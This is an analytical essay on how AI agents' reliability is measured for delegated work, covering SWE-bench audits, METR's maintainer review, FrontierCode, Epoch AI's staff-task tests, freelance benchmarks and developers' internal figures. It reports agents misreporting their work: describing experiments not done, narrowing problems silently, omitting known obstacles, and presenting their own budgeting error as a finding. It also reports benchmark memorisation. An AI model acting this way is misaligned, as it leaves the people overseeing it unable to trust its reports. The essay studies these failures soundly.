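Repeating a task shows whether an agent gets the same result under the same conditions, but an employer also cares about what happens when conditions change. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes a broader definition of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four dimensions, with twelve metrics across them. The table gives a central formula for each dimension.

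| Dimension | Question | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs give the same result? | mean of (2p − 1)^2 |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when conditions change? | accuracy under the change ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match results? | 1 − mean of (c − y)^2 |
| Safety | How often does the agent break a rule, and how badly? | 1 − chance of a violation × average severity |

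Here p is the agent's success rate on one task over repeated runs. For a given task, c is the agent's stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

The consistency formula gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails a task, as well as to one that always succeeds. The score is 1 whether p is 0 (the agent fails every time) or 1 (it succeeds every time), and it is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

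This is deliberate, because Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from capability, and consistent failures are easier to manage than random ones. But the score is misleading by itself. The formula gives Astra about 0.77 on ShellBench, and about a third of that comes from tasks Astra never passed. The formula can also penalize progress. If an agent that could never fix a certain bug starts fixing it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.

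Their consistency dimension also includes whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses a similar amount of computing on each run. A manager might not care about the order of the steps if the fix works, but it's hard to budget for an agent that uses 50 times as much computing on one run as on the next.

To measure robustness, the researchers make some of the agent's tools fail, change the format of its data, or reword its instructions without changing their meaning. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks normally and 48% with reworded instructions, its robustness score is 48/60, or 0.8. The agents generally coped well with broken tools and changed formats, but some did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. This would be a strange weakness in a person. A new engineer might not know what to do when a server goes down, but would look for the same bug whether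 told "customers are paying twice" or "we're double-charging people."

Predictability depends partly on calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches actual success. If an agent says it's 80% sure about each of 100 fixes, about 80 of them should work. To score this, the researchers ask the agent for its confidence after each task, group the answers by confidence level, and average the gap between confidence and success:

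calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |y_b − c_b|

N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, y_b is the group's success rate, and c_b is its average stated confidence.

To decide what to check, a manager needs an agent to be more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, which researchers call discrimination. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time and always says it's 70% sure is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence gives no clue about which 30% of its work is wrong. The formula in the table, a version of the Brier score, rewards both calibration and discrimination. An agent that says it's 90% sure loses only 0.01 if it succeeds but 0.81 if it fails.

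Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score and report it separately. Otherwise an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did something catastrophic the other 1% could still have an excellent average.

The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, up to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the rest had errors. Each model tried every task five times.

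Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, even though accuracy rose a lot. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Those models are better at estimating how often they'll be wrong, but they still can't reliably identify which work somebody should check. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

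These results probably understate progress in at least one way. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a problem, but the formula may also contribute, since a weak model gets full marks for consistency on tasks it always fails. The tests also came before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. However, the researchers reduced the randomness in the models' output where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

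One objection to the framework is that a capable enough agent would be reliable anyway, because an agent that completed every task would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully say it was certain each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but point out that current agents are far from completing every task. Astra's results on ShellBench support their point, since the best model in the test passed fewer than half the tasks in all three runs.

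### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

ShellBench can't easily separate inconsistency from difficulty, because some of its tasks may be too hard. *Humanity's First Exam*, from Google DeepMind (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), avoids most of this problem by using easy questions. Most people should be able to answer its 544 short prompts. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. Another requires naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

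The prompts come in 136 families of four closely related questions. The strictest measure, family pass^4, counts a family only if the model answers all four correctly across repeated attempts. The models answer without tools or a harness, so the results reflect the model alone.

The top five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. On family pass^4 they averaged 85.8%, so they made at least one error in about one family in seven. GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

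The gap is much wider for weaker models. All 12 representative models for which Kelly and colleagues give results scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4, which gives credit for succeeding within four attempts. But the lowest score on family pass^4 was 18.6%. That model could answer nearly all the questions, but not reliably. Inability explains very little of this gap, whereas ShellBench had many tasks that even Astra never passed.

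The researchers started each family with a question that at least one of five older models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Models would presumably do better on a representative sample of easy questions.

Visual mistakes account for 73% of the wrong answers. They include misjudging positions or directions in a picture and miscounting objects (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Extra reasoning helped far less with these questions than with text questions. An agent that only edits code and reads test results may rarely need to look at a picture. But an agent that checks its fix with a screenshot of the shop's checkout page could miss a second charge that a customer would notice.

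## FrontierCode: would a maintainer accept the code?

The shop's engineers might refuse to release a fix for the double charge even if it passed every test. It could fix card payments but leave the same bug in gift cards, or repeat fifty lines of code already in the repository. Open-source projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests. The maintainers, who run the project, decide which ones to merge into the main version. Coding benchmarks mostly use automated tests instead of maintainers' decisions, because tests cost much less than an expert's time.

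### Hidden tests

SWE-bench Verified became a standard coding benchmark after its release in 2024. Its 500 problems are real issues that 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that resolves the issue. It gets credit only if the change passes every test in two sets it can't see. One set checks that the change resolves the issue, and the other checks that it doesn't break anything that used to work.

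These tests come from the original pull request, so they can reject a different fix that works just as well. One issue is a request for a diagramming tool to read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests load a function named `get_annotation`, which the original developer wrote but the issue never mentions, so an agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails. In another case, the original pull request fixed three bugs but the agent's instructions describe only one, so the agent can fix that bug correctly and still fail.

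Both examples come from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model couldn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the audited problems, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The best models were failing about 19% of the benchmark at the time, so flawed problems may explain many of those failures.

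Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the issue, and the model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the option from a later version of the software. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of certain problems. OpenAI stopped reporting its results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

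That recommendation didn't last. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and then OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If models had failed every broken task, none could have scored much above 70%, so they must have passed some of them. A model can pass a broken task with an incomplete fix if the tests check too little. Human reviewers found such tests in 9.4% of the tasks, and OpenAI's automated review found them in 4.1%.

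For delegation, a test that accepts bad code is worse than one that rejects good code, because it gives the manager a reason to release an incomplete fix. Rejecting good code makes the agent look less capable than it is.

### What maintainers thought of code that passed

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers knew that humans had written some of the changes, but not which ones. METR asked them to review as they normally would, but without automated checks to run. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

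The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower based on the maintainers' decisions than on the test results.

METR adjusts both figures because the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though the projects had merged all of them. It divides each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate gets 50%. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. The true rate could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's confidence intervals don't account for this.

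METR also converted the results into time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the tests and about 8 minutes according to the maintainers. The benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length, so neither number is precise, but the difference is large.

Some of the reasons maintainers rejected changes would matter much more to an employer than others. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. The shop could live with clumsy payment code for a while, but customers would soon complain if they were still being charged twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

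METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found only one where a valid change had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit found flaws in most of the problems it examined, but this may not contradict METR's finding, because code that fails a flawed test can still be wrong. OpenAI also chose problems that models often failed, and METR's 27 issues weren't a random sample.

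The study doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw the maintainer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The models tested are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

### How FrontierCode grades

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark in which maintainers decide in advance what they would accept. Cognition, the company that makes Devin, released it in June. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a task description and the project's general guidelines on tests and style. The descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, so the agent has to infer from the code much of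 what the maintainer wants.

Every task has a list of grading criteria, and some of them are blocking, which means that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that didn't meet them. A solution passes if it meets all the blocking criteria, and the pass rate is the share of solutions that do. The score also takes into account how well a solution does on the whole weighted list, but any solution that misses a blocking criterion gets zero. In other words,

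score = pass rate × average mark of the solutions that pass

Cognition's headline figures are scores, which understate how often a maintainer would accept the code. If an agent's solutions meet all the blocking criteria in 6 of 10 runs, and those six earn an average of 80% of the available marks while the other four earn none, the pass rate is 60% but the score is 48%. A model that scores 45% must have met the blocking criteria in at least 45% of its runs, and probably more.

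Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level, averages the results for each level, and reports the highest average. The average doesn't show whether a model passes the same tasks every time, which ShellBench's pass^3 measured. Models also run in different harnesses. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside summary of the next version, lists Claude Code, Codex and Devin among them. It adds that a run gets zero if the agent used the internet unfairly, for instance by finding a page with the solution.

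A list of criteria can also misjudge code. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement for FrontierCode, which they describe in one place as a reduction in false positives (bad solutions that pass) compared with SWE-bench Pro, and in another as a reduction in all grading errors compared with "other leading benchmarks." These are quite different claims, and both are Cognition's own.

### The bug next door

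Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, made the test much harder. The tasks come from 55% more repositories than in the original version and have 43% more blocking criteria. The model solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than in version 1.1.

Cognition contrasts its tasks with a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent has to build a faster version of a Python library for analyzing networks. The task is hard, but its instructions list the features to leave out, explain how to treat odd cases, and require the new version to be at least 5,000 times faster than the original, so the agent doesn't have to guess what anyone wants.

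In one kind of FrontierCode task, the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code but don't mention that a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the reported bug follows the instructions but fails the criterion that covers the other one. If that criterion is blocking, the whole solution gets zero. In the online shop, an engineer who found that card payments went through twice whenever the connection timed out would check whether gift cards had the same problem. Other unstated requirements include reusing the project's existing code and writing tests that would catch a bug.

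Whether it is fair to fail an agent over an unstated requirement depends on whether a competent engineer could have worked it out. OpenAI counted unstated requirements as a flaw in SWE-bench Pro. Nobody could deduce from the issue that a function had to be called `get_annotation`, but a careful engineer would find the second bug by reading the nearby code. Some questions of style fall in between, and grades on those depend partly on one maintainer's taste.

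All the models scored lower on version 2.0, by very different amounts:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Gemini 4 Argon was 7 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on version 1.1 and 19 points behind on version 2.0, which has larger and less explicit tasks. The 7-point gap might not have mattered much to a company choosing between them, but a company that gives agents vague instructions would probably notice the 19-point gap.

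Newer models have raised the top score slightly. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic published these figures at Fable's launch, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 notes in *全球最强 AI 模型*. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra at about a fifth of the cost, but this doesn't show how either model compares with Fable.

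### Cognition's own model

Cognition, which designed FrontierCode, trained SWE-2, one of the models in the table. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promotes the model with its FrontierCode 1.1 score, saying it comes within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 and costs 64% less. Cognition also does business with the developers of other models in the test. It sells Devin, which runs on models from Anthropic and OpenAI as well as SWE-2, and Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, praises GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's launch announcement.

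The results for version 2.0 don't look like favoritism. Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compared. Its score fell by almost exactly as much as that of Kimi K3, the open model from another developer that Cognition built it from, so it's more likely that both models struggle with larger tasks than that version 1.1 inflated SWE-2's score. Version 1.1 could have done so even if Cognition never used the test questions in training, because a developer that knows what its own benchmark rewards can train a model in that direction.

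Alberti helped create FrontierCode, but he doesn't choose models by their benchmark scores. "We trust no eval," he told Anthropic the month after FrontierCode came out. Instead, Cognition's best developers use each new model for a day of real work and see whether they would keep its code. Epoch AI similarly tests models on its own staff's work.

### What would a human engineer score?

The published tables compare models only with each other, so they don't show whether 45.5% would be a poor score for an employee. The maintainer who wrote a task would presumably do very well on it, but a good engineer who had never seen the project, and who got the same short description and no feedback, might miss quite a few of the blocking criteria.

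METR's 68% is the closest available figure to a human score, but it is only a rough substitute. Those changes had already been through review, and first drafts would probably do worse. But the issues were old, and a maintainer may now object to something that was normal when the project merged it. The maintainers rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so most of their objections were presumably to details.

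FrontierCode may hold agents to a higher standard than many projects apply to people, because Cognition's quality checks suggest that even merged human code might lose marks. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding subtle problems in the merged code. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in the merged code, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

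Someone could find out by giving experienced engineers the same tasks in unfamiliar projects, allowing them one attempt, and grading them on the same criteria. A second round, in which both the engineers and the agents could respond to a reviewer's comments, would be even more useful to an employer. If an agent's code is acceptable after one round of comments, a bad first draft mainly takes up the reviewer's time. But if the agent fixes only what the reviewer mentions and leaves the same mistake elsewhere, the reviewer has to find every problem, which may be as much work as writing the code.

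## Epoch AI's test of models on its own staff's work

FrontierCode has no human scores, so it can't show how an employee would do. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, gives models tasks from its own staff's work and judges the results by the standard it applies to its staff. In November 2026 it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met that standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Two of them lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

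### Eleven tasks and a new hire's access

The method grew out of an experiment by the researcher Anson Ho, who describes it in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. He gave the best agents of the time tasks that he did regularly, and they failed every one, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

Epoch then built a larger set of tasks and in October published results for an earlier group of six models. The 11 tasks covered five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new hire would (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task, without help.

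Epoch AI graded the work by hand, using a rubric for each task that listed what the graders would look for in an employee's work. An agent that met every item would be good enough to take over the task. The two top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

That is 35 percentage points below the standard. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it, so the leaders' success rate was zero if only work accepted without changes counts. They also warn that the 65% may consist mostly of the easier items. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

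An average like this can rise for a long time before an employer gets much usable work, because the chances of failing each requirement compound, as they do across the steps of a long job. An agent with an independent 65% chance of meeting each of ten requirements would meet all ten about 1% of the time. At 95% each, it would meet them all about 60% of the time. The last few points on the rubric may therefore be worth more to an employer than all the earlier ones.

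### The chart that passed and the experiment that didn't

Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work.

Fable 5.1 did badly on a related design task, which was to make a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but it included so much information that the result was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. The model could draw a chart when told what to include, but it had more trouble deciding what to leave out. An editor can spot this mistake at a glance.

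GPT-6 Astra made a more worrying mistake when it ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set too low a token budget, the limit on how much text each model can produce, including its reasoning. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A budget that is too low can change how models rank as well as lower their scores. Suppose one model gets 90% of its answers right when it finishes, but thinks at length and runs out of budget on 30% of the questions. Its score is 63%. A weaker model gets 75% right when it finishes and runs out on only 5%, so it scores 71%. Someone who used these scores to choose a model would choose the weaker one.

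Someone who knew what to look for could easily have noticed Astra's mistake. The results included the blank runs, and a researcher who had run such experiments before would probably have checked the budget first. A manager without that experience would have seen a clear finding with a number attached. The agent hadn't hidden anything, but it had presented evidence of its own error as a discovery.

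### Why the leader of an index can still miss the standard

The ECI ranks models against each other, and no score on it corresponds to acceptable work at Epoch. Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks in general are a poor guide to whether a model's work would be acceptable. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty to measure progress over earlier models, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the tests.

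OpenAI's case for GPT-6.2 Astra in professional work also relies on comparisons between models. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step work. The scores include partial credit, and IBTimes UK notes that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Even if Astra's lead is real, both models could be well short of what an employer would accept.

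A single index number also averages a model's strengths and weaknesses. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points to Fable 5.1's 164, partly because of math, but it trailed 164 to 167 on software engineering (Jaeho Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). GPT-6.2 Astra has a similar profile on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank it first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A company that wants an agent for its codebase would care more about the software engineering assessment than the overall rank.

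In most jobs, good work on some steps doesn't make up for failure on another. If an analyst gathers excellent data and writes flawless code but misreads the result, the report isn't usable. Epoch's tasks require models to find their own context, use several tools and make judgments, so a weakness in any of these can make the whole job fail.

Task length probably isn't the main obstacle. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games of Slay the Spire, a long strategy video game, at base difficulty. At the highest difficulty it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game takes many unaided decisions and clicks, but the player always knows what counts as winning. On Epoch's tasks, the agent also has to work out what a good result looks like.

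### One employer's opinion

Eleven tasks with one attempt each can't give a precise success rate. An agent with a 16% chance of producing acceptable work on each task would still fail all 11 about one time in seven, so a result of zero doesn't mean the agent would never succeed. One attempt per task also can't show whether the agent would fail the same way again. ShellBench tested this by running every task three times.

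Epoch also stops testing tasks that models can already do. That makes sense for a test meant to find what models still can't do, but it means the remaining tasks are, partly by design, ones that models fail. Measuring how much of Epoch's total work agents could do would require adding the basic charts back in.

The graders know exactly what Epoch needs, but they are also judging possible replacements for themselves and their colleagues. If they know a model made a chart, they may look harder for faults than they would in a coworker's, or they may be lenient because they expected worse. The best protection against such bias would be to mix the models' work with employees' and hide who made each piece, though an editor who has seen a lot of AI writing might guess anyway.

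The models had no chance to revise their work after comments, like the agents whose code METR showed to maintainers. The test measures whether an agent can replace a worker unsupervised, which is more than many useful arrangements require.

Epoch's November result for GPT-6.2 Astra may come from an earlier version of the model. Hong's report came out on 17 November, the day OpenAI released Astra, and OpenAI has said that some early reviewers missed last-minute improvements. This wouldn't explain why Fable 5.2, which had been out for a week, also fell short of the standard.

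The result is also weaker evidence about programming than about office work in general. The leading models did best on coding and data analysis, and Epoch AI describes them as reliable on well-defined tasks. The researchers conclude only that models can't yet replace workers, "at least not at Epoch."

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers far more kinds of work than Epoch AI's test and draws on many more graders' decisions. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, built it from real freelance assignments. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including software development, architecture and video animation, according to Epoch AI's profile of the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 verified freelancers.

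Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours of professional work and was worth $200. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours each, so some must be much longer than the median. The index weights short and long projects equally. If agents succeed mostly on the short ones, the share of paid hours they could take over is smaller than the share of projects they complete.

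The main figure in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* is the automation rate, the share of projects on which human evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's work on the same project. This standard may be higher than the market's, because clients might accept slightly worse work if it cost a few dollars and arrived the same day.

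When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 2.1% and GPT-5 had 1.7%, according to the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype*. With 240 projects, those rates correspond to six, five and four successes, so only one project separated each agent from the next.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 464* that the best rate had reached 16.1% by July 2026, or roughly 39 projects. Chance in the choice of projects can't explain a rise of that size. This is fast progress for nine months, but the best agent was still behind the professional on about five projects in six.

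The July figure looks low beside METR's time horizons. METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview predicts success on about 57% of tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. The two tests differ in almost everything else, including the models. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, video or sound, so an agent has to judge how something looks or sounds, which METR's computer-graded tasks don't require. Still, a manager who relied on METR's curve at 11.5 hours and expected agents to finish half of such projects would have greatly overestimated them.

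Epoch's 65% isn't directly comparable to the 16.1% automation rate on freelance work, because Epoch's figure gives credit for every requirement met, while the automation rate counts only whole projects. Measured by whole tasks, agents did better on the freelance work than at Epoch.

Freelance projects are also easier to hand over than most of an employee's work, because the client has already decided what to ask for and put it in a brief. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents that score higher on the index to be more useful in practice, but argue that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents could do a whole profession. An agent could fix bugs well from a freelancer's brief and still not know, as an employee would, which of the shop's bugs to fix first.

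### Errors that only someone who knows the answer can find

The evaluators of freelance work can compare the result with a professional's version, but a manager who delegates a job usually has nothing to compare it with. This makes the hardest errors to deal with silent failures, which the manager could find only by already knowing the answer.

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent whether refunds fell after the double-charge fix went live in April. The shop's records show 400 refunds in March and 900 in April. The agent combines the two files, draws a neat chart and reports that refunds more than doubled. But the shop also changed its accounting software in April. The old program counted each refunded order once, and the new one counts every item in the order, so the number of refunded orders may have fallen.

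The code runs, the totals match the files, and the chart is clean. The manager wouldn't find the problem by rereading the report, and automated tests would catch it only if someone had thought to test for a change in what the numbers mean. The bookkeeper who remembers the new software would spot it at once. Without the bookkeeper, the manager might undo a fix that was working.

Silent failures also make agents look more reliable than they are. Suppose an agent does 100 jobs and gets 70 right, 20 visibly wrong and 10 silently wrong. The manager sees what look like 80 successes, but one in eight is wrong. A customer who sincerely praises an agent after weeks of use may be counting silent failures as successes.

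As agents improve, they may make fewer errors overall but a larger share of silent ones, if developers remove the obvious errors first. Ethan Mollick used Fable 5.2 before its launch and found it close to human experts on many computer tasks. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he writes that its remaining gaps are no longer simple errors or made-up facts, which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to spot.

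Some errors that don't show in an agent's finished work can be found in its log, the record of what it did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open scientific problems each, and Inc. Russia reports that about 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check of scientific integrity. Most often, the model had described work it hadn't done. Some papers contained figures that contradicted the model's logs, and in 21 cases the model had narrowed the problem without saying so. GPT-6 Astra had 11 papers with no violations, the most of any model.

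Those numbers need some caution because the judge was also GPT-6 Astra, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. Still, a manager could ask someone to compare a paper with its log, which doesn't require solving the scientific problem first. That check wouldn't have caught the refund error, since the agent did combine the files as it said.

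Honest reporting by the agent would help with both kinds of error, but the newest models have become slightly worse at it. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

How much a manager gains from delegating depends on the cost of checking. If a job takes H hours by hand, an agent does it correctly with probability p, and a reliable check takes c hours, then delegating and checking takes

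c + (1 − p) × H

hours on average, assuming that the manager redoes every failed job from scratch. This saves time only if c is less than p × H. For an eight-hour job and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, the check has to take less than 6.4 hours, which is easy when a glance at a chart or a run of the tests is enough. With a silent failure, the only reliable check may be to do the whole job again. That takes eight hours, so the manager saves nothing, however often the agent turns out to have been right.

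## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google report about their own agents

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably delegate more work to agents than any other companies, and many of the people who delegate it are experts who can check the results. Their internal records cover thousands of real jobs, compared with Epoch AI's eleven. But the companies sell the agents and choose which figures to publish, and AI models do much of the rating.

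### Who rates the work

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's contribution. A model might overrate another model's contribution, or miss what a researcher worked out in conversation before using the agent. The 26% is a share of work, not a success rate, so it could rise without Claude becoming more reliable.

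OpenAI publishes success rates. In its September report, it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern," which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't say how often the system has to succeed, so meeting it doesn't show how reliable the agents are.

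To measure success, OpenAI has an AI agent review the sessions in which researchers used coding agents. The reviewer sorts tasks by how long they would probably take a human and decides whether each one succeeded. The September figures leave out every task whose outcome was uncertain, which could change the success rate a lot. Suppose researchers delegate 100 tasks, the reviewer can't tell whether 20 of them succeeded, and 40 of the other 80 did. The reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

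Silent failures could inflate the rate further, because a reviewer relying on the available evidence may accept the same wrong result the researcher did. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

### How a successful task can still need help

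In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI counted these tasks as successes because the researcher ended up with the right result.

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find the cause of the double charge, and it spends an hour on the wrong part of the code. The engineer tells it to look at what happens when a payment times out, and the agent then finds and fixes the bug. The task succeeds, but the engineer supplied the most important idea. If 50 of 100 such tasks succeed and 30 of those 50 needed help, the success rate is 50%, but the agent completed only 20% of the tasks alone.

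OpenAI's November figures appear to count only unaided successes, since OpenAI describes them as tasks that agents complete "on their own," so there is no need to halve them to allow for human help. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Researchers don't always intervene because an agent has failed. They may have changed their mind about what they wanted, or answered a sensible question that a new employee would also have asked. But somebody still had to be available, and OpenAI's researchers have less and less time for each agent. By October they were running the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours of agent work, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских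 задач* (2026). A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours would have about 10 minutes for each hour of agent work.

### Which jobs go well

The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of a model | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
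| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The agents do worst on some of the work that most resembles ordinary software engineering. A company that wants an agent to change its payment system should probably expect results closer to the bottom of this table than the top, although OpenAI's systems are unusually complicated. The 79% for monitoring may overstate the agents' skill, because if most training runs go well, an agent that always reported that everything was fine would usually be right.

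These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because the average can rise when researchers delegate more of the easier jobs. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of the delegated work to half, the overall success rate rises from about 30% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that part of its increase may have come from changes in what researchers chose to delegate.

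The success rate could instead understate the agents' improvement if researchers give better agents harder problems. OpenAI said in September that its researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer work than before. Measuring the improvement would require giving old and new agents the same set of real tasks.

### Sixteen minutes or several hours

The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these internal figures to argue that METR's chart greatly exaggerates what agents can do at work. He puts their 80% horizon at about 16 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes on Google's. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. Naam takes the Google figure from a chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it can't show a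 trend.

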